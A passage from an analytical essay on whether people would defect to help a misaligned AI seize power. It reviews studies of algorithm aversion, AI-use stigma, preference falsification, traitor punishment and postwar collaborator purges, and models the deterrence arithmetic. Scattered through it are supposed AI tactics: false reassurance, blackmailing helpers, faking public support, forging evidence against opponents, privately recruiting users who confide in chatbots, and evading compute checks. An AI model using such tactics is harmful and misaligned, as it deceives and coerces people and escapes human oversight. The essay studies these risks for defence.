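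A misaligned AI could use both. It might tell the owner of the hosting company that thousands of people were already working with it, which would reassure her about its competence and raise her estimate of its chances of success. It might describe the job as routine work to keep servers online. The experiments did not involve anything like treason, and an intervention that makes people comfortable with a machine's sales forecast may not make them comfortable with a frightening request. Still, an aversion that shifts this easily in the laboratory is unreliable protection against a persuasive AI.

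### What training does

Soldiers and officials who work with AI may respond differently from the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion attributed to an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers scripted these suggestions, some right and some wrong, rather than using a real model.

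In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets took the survey in May 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT, so three years of wider experience with AI may explain some of the gap that Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute to military education.

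The cadets were about as willing to take advice from an AI as from a human, switching in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. The description of the adviser's record mattered more. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as having extensive testing and training, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing them. People who judge advisers this way are hard to persuade with an untested system but have no particular resistance to an AI with an excellent record.

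Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than excessive trust. This figure probably exaggerates the aversion. The experiment had 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of its nine conditions included AI advice, so we would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, which seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then be counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

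### More use, less acceptance

Acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland between 2022 and 2023, when it should have risen if people were simply getting used to the technology. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including detecting fake news, granting a loan, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

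Averaged over the seven, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share that wanted humans to decide without any AI involvement rose from 18% to 26%. Both shares rose even though 45% of people in the second survey had used ChatGPT.

In 2023 two-thirds of answers still favoured some form of cooperation between humans and AI. Support for a human deciding with advice from AI hardly changed, from 42% to 41%. Support for AI deciding with a human checking fell from 30% to 26%, and support for AI deciding alone fell from 8% to 7%. Support therefore fell most for the arrangements in which AI makes the decision, which fits the experiments in which people accepted an AI adviser more readily than an AI that acted.

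The Swiss figures and the experiments can both be right because they measure different things. Most of the experiments compared a person's response to an AI with their response to a human, while the survey asked whether an AI should have the power to decide at all. Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot to check drug doses and comes to trust its answers because they are nearly always correct. She also realises, for the first time, that her hospital could let such a system decide which patients stop treatment. She may reject that more firmly than she would have in 2022, perhaps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, she may want the decision made by someone whom a family can argue with and who will have to answer for it.

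Baumann and colleagues suggest instead that news reports about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical. If so, people's trust in AI's answers may have fallen along with their acceptance of its authority. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it measured acceptance but not trust and didn't follow the same people over time. The data also come only from Switzerland, and the second survey is now more than three years old.

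### From distrust to refusal

In the rule for one person's choice, belief in an AI's competence raises *p*, while objection to its authority lowers *v*, because helping it to rule would feel wrong. The person in the worked case defects once *p* passes 0.55, so she changes sides if better AI raises her estimate of its chances from 0.5 to 0.6. But if she has meanwhile come to dislike the idea of machines in charge, so that her *v* is −20, her threshold is 0.65 and she stays loyal. Rising trust and falling acceptance could therefore roughly cancel out, but nobody knows their relative sizes.

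The reward, *G*, depends on whether she believes the AI's promises, and its competence gives her little reason to. An AI that forecasts well can still lie, and a more capable one could break its word at less risk to itself. The experiments on algorithm aversion mostly don't test this, because they use models for tasks such as predicting students' grades, where deception isn't a concern. A person might trust an AI about medicine or the weather but not about how it will treat her after a takeover. That distrust would be a much better defence against collaboration than doubts about machine judgement, and it wouldn't have to fade as AI improves.

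Neither the experiments nor the survey measured willingness to defect. The participants were choosing an adviser for a legitimate task, and they betrayed no one by following a machine's advice. The Swiss survey told respondents to think about existing AI systems and set aside "unrealistic" machines like Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Someone who would like AI to set insurance premiums may be horrified by an AI government. A person who insists on a human doctor and judge may still rent servers to an AI because she expects it to win and wants to be on good terms with it.

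## Stigma and hidden support

A person who expects an AI to win may still keep away from it because of what her friends would think. This stigma, or loss of standing, can be imposed without a court and with little effort, since anyone can stop returning a neighbour's calls. Neighbours can also shun a defector while the outcome is still open, whereas the authorities can punish her only if humans win.

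This is why *S*, in the rule for one person's choice, isn't multiplied by 1 − *p*, and why stigma can deter even someone who is certain that the AI will win. In the worked case *S* was 10, and raising it to 40 moves the threshold from 0.55 to 0.7. But if she is sure her neighbours will never find out what she is doing, *S* is zero and her threshold falls to 0.5, so stigma deters open support much more than secret help.

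### What people already pay for using AI

Several teams have measured the stigma of using ordinary AI at work, but nobody has measured the stigma of helping a hostile one. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes their designs. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention using it.

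They were right to worry. In the second experiment, 1,215 people rated fictional employees and thought worse of those who had help from AI than of those who had help from another source or none. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to favour candidates who didn't either, but managers who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. The stigma therefore depends on the job and on who is judging, and someone whose friends are all AI enthusiasts may not feel it.

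Disclosing AI use also reduces trust in the person who discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this effect in all 13 of its experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had checked the AI's work, did not prevent the loss. General aversion to algorithms does not fully explain it, according to OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the experiments.

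Unlike Reif and colleagues' hiring managers, frequent AI users in these experiments still trusted the discloser less, though people with favourable views of technology reacted less strongly. This is compatible with Reif and colleagues' finding, because a manager can expect a candidate who uses AI to do the job well and still trust her a little less as a person.

People were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their use of AI. If that also holds for worse secrets, stigma could help a misaligned AI keep its helpers. Suppose the woman with the hosting company has done the AI one small favour and regrets it. The AI can threaten to tell her family and customers, and the threat is stronger the more they would despise her for helping.

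### Paying to punish

Some people will give up money to penalise an AI user. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in the UK 40p each to keep or spend on destroying other people's earnings. Each of these other people had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in five grids, and some could look up an AI's answers. Every penny spent destroyed 5p of the bonus, and the spender gained nothing in return.

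On average, people destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the AI for all five grids, and about 10% of the bonus of someone who had no access to it. Destroying 36% cost them about 7p. They destroyed more for each additional grid on which a person had used the AI, although those who regularly used AI reacted less strongly to heavy use.

This may be because the AI users had earned the same bonus for less work, which is a simpler explanation than hostility towards people who side with machines. The experiment had no comparison group that took a shortcut without AI, such as copying from a friend, so the results don't separate dislike of AI from dislike of unearned money.

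### From office tools to betrayal

Penalties for using office tools are weak evidence about penalties for betrayal. People in these experiments mostly objected to laziness, incompetence or unfairness, but they would condemn a defector for helping an enemy, even if she were hard-working and extremely competent. They would presumably despise her far more than they resent a colleague who uses a chatbot, but we can't estimate how much more from these experiments.

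The two kinds of stigma may also change differently over time. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six questioned whether this was socially appropriate, and one frequent complaint was that it was not common practice. That complaint will lose its force if everyone starts doing it. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that using AI reveals less about a person as the tools become standard. The stigma attached to betrayal would not fade merely because people had got used to AI tools at work.

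In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett report something somewhat closer to a judgement of disloyalty. People drew far less criticism for using AI to write code or organise a schedule than for using it in social tasks that bind people together, where observers inferred that the user cared less. If people resent someone for letting a machine write a personal message, they would plausibly resent her for helping one to seize power, but this is an inference from a very mild offence.

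Hostile labels show that some of the contempt is aimed at the machines themselves. "Clanker", an insult for battle droids in *Star Wars*, spread online in 2025 as a slur for robots and chatbots. A ready-made insult makes disapproval even easier to express, and it can embarrass anyone who seems fond of a machine. But many people use the word as a joke, probably including some who are attached to their own chatbots, so its popularity is a poor measure of how many people are hostile to AI.

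### Hiding it

When using AI lowers people's standing, some use it less and others hide their use. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with help from AI recommendations. An evaluator would choose some of them for better-paid work, and everyone knew the evaluator was supposed to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task. Almog varied whether the evaluator could also see how often a worker had switched to the AI's answer.

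Workers switched to the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy, which was supposed to decide who got more work, fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good record did not help. When Almog later rehired some of the workers to rate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer.

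The watched workers relied on the AI only about one-seventh less than the others did, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they had a lower opinion of it.

People may also understate their AI use in surveys. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students how much they and their peers used AI. The students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves, and the researchers suspect that shame made them understate their own. KQED reports a gap of 30 percentage points and notes that the students may instead have overestimated their peers' use, or done both.

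In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people who reported that they had not used the AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, while people whose non-use was on record lost 9.7%. The difference is small, but it suggests that when people can use AI secretly, even those who don't use it come under some suspicion.

### Preference falsification

Social pressure can lead people to express views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh what they believe against what they would lose by saying it. Each person has a threshold, the amount of open support a view needs before they will express it. Nobody can see anyone else's threshold, so a cause can seem to have little support until shortly before many people openly support it. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised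 almost everybody.

Consider an invented town of 1,000 people in which 10% privately favour handing power to an AI but only 2% say so.

| People who privately favour the AI | When they will say so |
|---|---|
| 20 | Whatever others do |
| 30 | When open support reaches 3% |
| 30 | When open support reaches 5% |
| 10 | When open support reaches 8% |
| 10 | Never |

At first nothing happens, because open support is at 2% and nobody else will speak below 3%. Then a popular local doctor comes out in favour, which encourages ten of the people who were waiting for 3% to speak up early. That makes 3%, so the other 20 in their group join them, bringing the total to 5%. The next 30 then speak, which makes 8%, and ten more follow. Open support has risen from 2% to 9% without anyone changing their mind about the AI.

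Small differences in the thresholds matter a great deal. If the 30 people who were waiting for 5% open support had been waiting for 6%, open support would have stopped at 5%. An ordinary poll beforehand would have found 2% support in either case.

Whether people reach their thresholds also depends on how much support they think they see, which an AI could fake. In this town, ten convincing false accounts would be enough to start the process. But open support can't exceed 10% unless some of the other 900 people change their minds, whereas in Kuran's revolutions much of the population had been hiding its opposition. Experiments on tipping points could test whether a vocal minority can persuade them. Saying that an AI should rule is also much easier than helping it, so most of the 90 people who speak up would probably never become defectors.

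### Who can see the sympathisers

Stigma makes open recruitment harder. People who sympathise with a misaligned AI can't advertise for members or hold public meetings without being shunned, and many of them will think they are alone. But their sympathy can survive the stigma, and people defending against the AI will find that sympathy hard to measure.

Researchers can use a list experiment to measure opinions that people are ashamed to admit. Half the participants see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, and everybody reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has admitted anything. However, the method is imprecise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1 and each half contains 1,000 people, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The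 true figure could be between 1% and 19%, and the method could not detect an opinion held by one person in a thousand.

An AI may find sympathisers more easily than pollsters can. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people disclosed about as much about themselves to artificial partners as to human ones. A man who would never tell his wife that he hopes the machines win might tell a chatbot, because it won't think less of him. A misaligned AI with access to such conversations could approach these potential defectors privately, one at a time, while stigma kept them hidden from everyone else.

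### Whether stigma changes minds

One reply, which Kuran himself accepted, is that stigma eventually changes private belief. When people stop defending a view in public, others no longer hear the arguments for it, and a generation may grow up without ever considering it. On this account, the town's hidden 8% would shrink because no one would be persuading others to join them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that norms affect what people feel as well as what they do in front of others. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm whose first report disappoints the client. The employee had got help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and had seen which of these colleagues normally used. When colleagues normally used the analyst, people who imagined using the AI reported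 1.14 points more regret, on a five-point scale, than those who imagined asking the analyst. When colleagues normally used the AI, the difference was 0.62 points.

The participants in that experiment had no audience to impress, so the norm probably affected their feelings and not just their outward behaviour. But they only imagined the regret, and the experiment tested norms in favour of AI use rather than a stigma against helping an enemy.

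Familiarity with AI may also reduce stigma. Reif and colleagues, like Niszczota and Grützner, found that regular AI users judged other users less harshly. If stigma keeps people from using AI, they may never develop that tolerance. But tolerant people may instead have been more willing to use AI in the first place.

The evidence that stigma makes people hide their preferences is stronger than the evidence that it changes them, because Almog observed real workers making choices that could affect their pay. The workers also began hiding their preferences quickly, within a job that took about half an hour, whereas the change in belief that Kuran describes takes years of silence. If a conflict with an AI developed over months, stigma would probably silence many sympathisers well before it changed their minds.

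## Why groups punish traitors, and when the threat deters

Neighbours lose little by shunning a defector. Groups often go further and fine, expel or even kill members who help a rival, although the punishers give up time, money or safety to do so.

### Worse than an outsider

In 1988 the psychologists Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens asked Belgians to judge a likable, neutral or unlikable person who was either Belgian or North African. As Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001) recount in *Protecting the Ingroup*, people rated the likable Belgian above the likable North African, but the unlikable Belgian below the unlikable North African. Psychologists call this harsher treatment of a group's own bad members the black sheep effect. The usual explanation, from social identity theory, is that a bad member spoils the group's image, and condemning him lets the others treat him as not really one of them.

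Coull and colleagues tested this explanation on 63 psychology students at Louvain. The students read about four psychologists, one of whom interrupted his patients and mixed up their records, while a tape played facts about Andorra. Those who identified strongly with psychologists judged the disruptive one more harshly. They also did worse on questions about what the tape said while they read about him, which suggests that they put effort into explaining him away. If people react to bad humans the same way, those with the most species solidarity would be the most eager to punish defectors, and people who care little about humanity as a group might make little effort to.

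*How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014) examined how people judge those who change sides. The researchers labelled each of 45 students a "spherical" or "squared" viewer, then showed them a scripted chat room in which four members of one of these groups were solving a logic puzzle. One of the four said he was leaving to work with the other group, and another said he was staying. The students rated both on qualities such as likeability and selfishness. They rated the person who switched lower when he was leaving their own group than when he was leaving the rival group.

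That comparison is between two people who changed sides, whereas the popular belief is that a traitor is worse than a loyal enemy. The averages support that belief indirectly. Students rated loyal rivals above rivals who had switched sides, and rated both above members of their own group who had switched. But the difference between the two kinds of switcher was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and the rival group was just a few strangers working on a puzzle.

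The students gave low ratings even to rivals who had switched to the students' own side. A person who defects to an AI might likewise find that its other human helpers don't think much of her. The AI could also infer that someone who has betrayed one side may betray another, which gives her a further reason to doubt its promises.

In a second experiment, with 75 people in India, Travaglino and colleagues compared members who joined the rival group with members who just left. People rated their own group's members lower for joining the rival than for leaving. For those who just left, ratings did not differ significantly by which group they had belonged to. People seem to resent help to the other side most, so they would probably judge a person who stayed out of a conflict with an AI less severely than one who took the AI's money.

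Rothgerber (2014), in *Evaluation of Ingroup Disloyalty Within a MultiGroup Context*, expected small groups with a moral cause to be especially hard on disloyal members, because one person's lapse can tempt others or undermine the group's message. Vegans, the most distinct and vulnerable group in his first experiment, judged disloyalty more harshly than the other groups did. Humanity is the largest group and nobody can leave it, so people may be less angry at someone who betrays the species than members of a small resistance cell would be at an informer, who can get them all killed.

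People who think less of a traitor don't always punish him more. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (Rullo, Presaghi and Livi, 2015), 52 students played a competitive game in groups of four. They rated an aggressive player lower if he was from their own group, but they did not retaliate against him more harshly. *The black sheep effect* cites a bargaining experiment in which people did punish unfair members of their own group more. The evidence for harsher opinions is therefore better than the evidence for harsher penalties.

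### When the black sheep is a robot

People could direct the same hostility at an AI they had thought of as a teammate, such as the escaped model that the engineer regarded as "ours". In *The black sheep effect*, psychology students in Sydney tracked a hidden object under moving cups while two Nao robots offered advice. The experimenters told the students that psychologists at their university had designed one robot's algorithm and engineers in Cape Town had designed the other's, but a hidden person controlled both robots.

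The first experiment, with 18 students, tested whether this story was enough to create favouritism. Students sat closer to their own university's robot (136 cm away on average, against 150 cm) and chose it 33 times out of 45 when they had to ask a robot to restart the game. But they did not take its advice more often.

In the second experiment, with 72 students, one robot was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Students rated the less accurate robot as less intelligent and less trustworthy if it was on their own side than if it was the outsider. They also sat further from their own inaccurate robot (151 cm) than from the more accurate outsider (134 cm), but they may just have preferred the better robot. During the game, lower accuracy reduced their trust only in the outsider, and they kept taking advice from an inaccurate robot on their own side that they later rated poorly.

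The students never learned which answers were correct, so they could notice only that one robot disagreed with them more. An argumentative teammate is a poor stand-in for one that has been plotting against its team. Still, what the students said about their own robot didn't match how they acted on its advice, which is a reason not to assume that an AI's owners will turn against it promptly.

### Who pays for the punishment

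Punishing a traitor benefits everyone on her former side, but the burden falls on whoever does it. In *Punish or perish?*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund explains this problem using a game for six people who have $10 each. They can keep the money or put it in a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six. If everyone contributes, each person ends up with $30. If one person keeps her $10 while the others contribute, she ends up with $35 and they get $25 each.

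Now suppose the players can fine one another, and each dollar a player spends takes three dollars from the target. If the five contributors each spend a dollar to fine the free rider, she drops to $20 and they drop to $24 each, so keeping her money no longer pays. However, any one of the five would have been a dollar better off leaving the fining to the other four, so purely selfish players would never fine anyone and the threat would be empty.

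Real people do pay to punish free riders. Sigmund describes an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players played six rounds without fines and then six with them. They never met the same person twice, so nobody could gain later from punishing a free rider. Without fines, average contributions began at slightly more than half of the players' money and then fell. With fines, they began at close to 60% and rose quickly to almost 100%. In an earlier paper, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter report that players punished someone more heavily the further he fell below the group's standard.

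These results show that the threat of punishment can change behaviour even when no authority enforces it. But the fines were expensive, and Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in the rounds that allowed them. Players did better when they could also refuse to help free riders in a separate game. They fined one another less, aimed the fines more accurately and contributed more, which suggests that shunning and formal penalties can work well together.

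The public may not behave like the students who usually take part in these experiments. Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto (2013), in *Norms of Punishment*, ran a similar game with students and with a sample of the general population from the same area. The chance to punish made the students cooperate more, but not the general population. When punishment wasn't possible, the general population had cooperated more than the students.

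Punishment can also keep people loyal to a bad cause. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which punishment helped enforce contributions to the group even though they were wasteful. An online community devoted to an AI could likewise punish any member who reported it to the police.

### The chance of getting caught

In Fehr and Gächter's game, players could see who had contributed, so a free rider had little chance of going unnoticed. A defector who secretly rents out servers has a much better chance. Criminologists distinguish the certainty of punishment, the chance that an offender is caught and punished, from its severity. In the rule for one person's choice, certainty corresponds to *k* and severity to *F*.

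The rule depends only on the product of *F* and *k*. With the earlier numbers, a person defects when *p*, her estimate of the AI's chance of winning, is above 0.55. Raising either *F* from 200 to 400 or *k* from 0.5 to 1 moves that threshold to 0.70. Real offenders don't seem to treat the two as equivalent. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the sentence. One likely reason is that people deciding whether to commit a crime give little weight to extra years in prison that are far in the future.

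Most of this research is about ordinary crimes such as theft, which people often commit on impulse. Helping an AI take power would usually take more thought, so a defector might pay closer attention to the penalty than a burglar does. But severe penalties can also discourage people from reporting defectors. A man who would report his sister if she faced two years in prison might keep quiet if she faced execution, which would lower *k*. Checks on who is renting computing power would raise *k* without this side effect, though a clever AI would presumably try to evade them.

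### Penalties that depend on winning

Making punishment more certain or more severe does little to deter someone who is convinced that the AI will win. Suppose she puts its chance at 0.9. Her expected gain from helping is 90. With a penalty of 200, her expected punishment is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10, and stigma adds another 10. Doubling the penalty raises the total from 20 to 30, and she still defects. The penalty would have to reach 1,600 to match her expected gain. If 200 stands for a long prison sentence, it is hard to imagine a punishment eight times worse.

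A penalty imposed during the conflict avoids this problem because, like stigma, it doesn't depend on who wins. Suppose she also faces a 40% chance of a penalty of 200 before the outcome is known. That adds 80 to her expected loss, whatever she thinks of the AI's chances of winning.

| Penalties | Threshold | Expected punishment and stigma at *p* = 0.9 | Her choice at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
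| 200 after a human victory | 0.55 | 20 | Defects |
| 400 after a human victory | 0.70 | 30 | Defects |
| 200 after a human victory, and a 40% chance of 200 during the conflict | 0.95 | 100 | Stays loyal |

An AI that wants human helpers therefore has a reason to convince them that it is certain to win, and to hide them from the police in the meantime. If they expect the human government to disappear, the AI doesn't need to offer them protection from its courts.

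### Killing informers during a conflict

Resistance movements in occupied Europe also punished collaborators before victory. In Poland, underground courts passed death sentences on informers and on people who blackmailed Jews in hiding. The Danish resistance killed about 400 people as suspected informers between 1943 and 1945, usually without a trial, and some of them were innocent. Unlike the trials and reprisals after liberation, these killings happened while Germany still ruled, so even a collaborator who expected a German victory had reason to fear them. Nobody knows how many people they deterred, because people who decide not to inform rarely leave a record of it.

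The Provisional IRA's campaign against informers in Northern Ireland shows how badly such punishment can go wrong. In 1972 the IRA abducted and killed Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten, and later said that she had been an informer. In 2006 the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland found no evidence of this. The IRA unit responsible for finding and interrogating suspected informers included a British agent, known as Stakeknife. A police inquiry, Operation Kenova, concluded in its 2024 interim report that his work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

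A misaligned AI could similarly forge messages that incriminated its most effective opponents, or help run the software that the authorities used to pick out suspects. It could also exploit ordinary malice. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that many people in civil wars denounce their neighbours over private quarrels, and that violence which doesn't distinguish the guilty from the innocent tends to be counterproductive.

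Suppose loyal people also face a 10% chance of the 200 penalty during the conflict, through mistakes or grudges. Under the rule, staying loyal then carries an expected penalty of 20, which lowers the extra deterrent from 80 to 60 and the threshold for defecting from 0.95 to 0.85. The woman who puts the AI's chance at 0.9 now defects, even if she has no sympathy for those wrongly punished. Anger at the injustice might drive others to defect even if fewer loyal people were punished.

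### Giving people a way back

Harsh penalties can also discourage people who have already defected from confessing. Suppose the woman with the hosting company has helped the AI for a month and now puts its chance of winning at 0.4. This example leaves out stigma, which she may face either way. If she carries on, her expected reward is 40 and her expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60, a net loss of 20. If she confesses, she gives up the reward and the authorities are certain to punish her if humans win, so her expected loss is 0.6 × 200 = 120. She will carry on, even though she thinks the AI will probably lose and wishes she had never started.

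An amnesty reduces her loss from confessing to zero, so she does better to come back. In this example, it would win back anyone who put the AI's chance below one-half. Raising the penalty for those who stayed with the AI to 400 would raise that threshold to two-thirds. A severe penalty can therefore make an amnesty more attractive, if people believe both the threat and the offer.

An amnesty would also weaken the AI's hold over people it was blackmailing, because someone who can safely go to the police herself has little reason to fear being reported. During the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese government ran an American-backed programme called Chieu Hoi, which offered amnesty to Viet Cong who defected. Officials counted more than 100,000 defectors, though many had probably never been committed fighters.

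The prospect of forgiveness could make people more willing to defect. A short deadline would reduce this danger, as would requiring the person to hand over useful information. Competition authorities already do something similar with price-fixing cartels. They offer immunity to the first company that confesses, which gives each member a reason to worry that another will confess first. An AI with several human helpers might have trouble keeping them all quiet if they had such an offer.

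The public may be harder to persuade. If people with the most species solidarity are also the angriest at traitors, the strongest supporters of a defence against AI could also be the most opposed to letting defectors go free. If a government gave in and prosecuted someone who had come back under an amnesty, the remaining defectors would be much less likely to trust its next offer.

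## The punishment of collaborators in Western Europe after 1944

Threats to punish traitors after a victory are easier to believe if earlier victors carried theirs out. Between 1944 and the early 1950s, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark all tried to punish people who had helped their German occupiers. *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared* (Huyse, 2009) describes punishments across Europe that ranged from killings without trial to criminal prosecution and dismissal from private firms. These purges are the best historical evidence about what might happen to people who sided with AI if humans won, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the threat of punishment would stop anyone from doing so.

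### Five purges in figures

The figures below are rounded where historians give only estimates.

| Country | Population in 1945 | Case files | Convictions | Death sentences | Executions | People who lost civic rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40 million | 311,263 | about 98,000 | 6,763 | about 1,500 | 95,000 |
| Belgium | 8.3 million | 405,067 | 53,005 | 2,940 | 242 | about 90,000 |
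| Netherlands | 9.2 million | about 425,000 people named | about 60,000 | 152 | 40 | tens of thousands |
| Norway | 3.1 million | about 93,000 | about 46,000 | 45 | 37 | tens of thousands |
| Denmark | 4.0 million | about 40,000 arrests | about 13,500 | 78 | 46 | most of those convicted |

Norway punished about 1.5% of its population, roughly six times the French share. Its share was higher largely because its government in exile had made membership of the Norwegian fascist party, Nasjonal Samling, an offence in itself, and many members accepted a fixed penalty without a trial. France and Belgium executed far more people relative to their size than the other three countries. The execution totals include some Germans.

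Most of the French figures come from Bergère's *L'épuration en France*, which gives a total of about 1,500 executions. Older accounts often give 767 because they count only the special courts that the new government set up to try collaborators, and leave out another 769 people shot on the orders of military courts. The figure of 6,763 death sentences also leaves out the military courts, and many of the people sentenced had fled.

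Historians have generally revised the French totals upwards. *L'épuration en France* (Rousso, 1992) argued that earlier sources had underestimated the legal purge, and *The Purge in France* (Rousso, 2006) suggested that historians had perhaps relied too heavily on Peter Novick's pioneering 1968 work. *L'épuration administrative en France après la Libération* (Rouquet, 1992) held that the number of civil servants purged was probably close to twice the usual figure. Bergère now gives a figure of 22,000 to 28,000.

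Counts of Belgian death sentences differ mainly because some include people sentenced in their absence. *Justice in Post-War Belgium* (Conway, 1997) gives 2,940, while the encyclopedia *1914-1918-online* gives 1,240. The lower number seems to cover only defendants who were in court, since *Les 242 dernières exécutions en Belgique*, a study of the military courts' archives, found 1,226 death sentences in such cases. The 400,000 prosecutions mentioned in the encyclopedia were case files. Prosecutors closed more than 71% of them, usually because they could not identify the offender, the suspect had died or the evidence was too weak.

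Brants (2015) warns in *Complicated Legacies of Justice* that exact figures for the Netherlands are generally impossible. The first weeks after liberation were chaotic, and some files are missing, are duplicated or cover more than one case.

### Killings without trial and shaved heads

In addition to the 1,500 people whom French courts executed, resistance fighters and crowds killed others without a proper trial. Historians now estimate about 9,000 such killings, though critics of the Resistance long claimed 100,000 or more. A map by Fabien Lostec, which Bergère reproduces, shows an average of 2.08 summary executions per 10,000 people in 88 departments. If that rate held for the whole country, the total would be about 8,300.

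Most of these killings took place before or during the liberation, so they belong partly with the wartime killings of informers. Once de Gaulle's government was in control, it tried to stop such killings. In a speech at Rouen in October 1944, he insisted that justice was a matter for the state alone.

Crowds also punished women by shaving their heads, often in a town square and sometimes before parading them through the streets. Fabrice Virgili's *La France virile* (2000) estimates that this happened to about 20,000 women in France between 1943 and 1946. Fewer than half of the women in his records were accused of sleeping with Germans, although that is the popular explanation for the shavings. Others had allegedly informed on neighbours, worked for the Germans or supported them politically. Crowds rarely shaved the heads of men who had done the same things.

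A woman who had dated a German soldier was easy to find and had little protection, whereas an anonymous informer might never be identified. People punishing defectors after a failed AI takeover could also make the mistake of focusing on the easiest targets, such as a lonely man openly in love with a chatbot, rather than a company director who had secretly sold an AI the use of his servers.

### New offences for old acts

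The governments wanted quick trials, partly to keep crowds from taking revenge, but their treason laws did not cover much of what people had done under occupation. A man who edited a pro-German newspaper or joined a fascist party had not necessarily committed treason under laws written for spies and deserters. Several governments therefore changed the law and applied the changes retroactively.

France tried serious cases of collaboration under treason laws that predated the occupation. In August 1944 it also created a retroactive offence, national indignity, for people who since June 1940 had willingly helped Germany or its allies, or had damaged the unity of the nation or the liberty and equality of the French. Joining a collaborationist organisation could be enough for a conviction. The penalty was national degradation, which took away the right to vote and hold public office and barred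 people from professions such as law, teaching and journalism. Civic chambers, separate from the courts that tried treason, dealt with the lesser cases.

The lawyers who designed this offence argued that it was not retroactive punishment, because a collaborator had already made himself unworthy of full citizenship and the court merely recognised the fact. This distinction probably mattered little to someone who had lost his profession. The philosopher Raymond Aron described the purge more accurately in October 1945, when he called it a revolutionary act in legal form that was bound to disappoint both revolutionaries and legalists.

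Collaborators who had changed sides could escape punishment. Bergère records that the civic chambers convicted 3,184 people but lifted the penalty because of their acts of resistance. Anyone who foresaw this had a good reason to help the Resistance before the Germans left.

In December 1942, Belgium's government in exile issued a decree under which prosecutors no longer had to prove that an informer or political collaborator had meant to do harm. The decree also treated the Soviet Union as Belgium's ally, so the courts could punish the volunteers who had been going to fight on the Eastern Front since 1941. Nearly every form of collaboration could in principle carry the death penalty. The government published the decree in London, so few of the people it threatened could read it.

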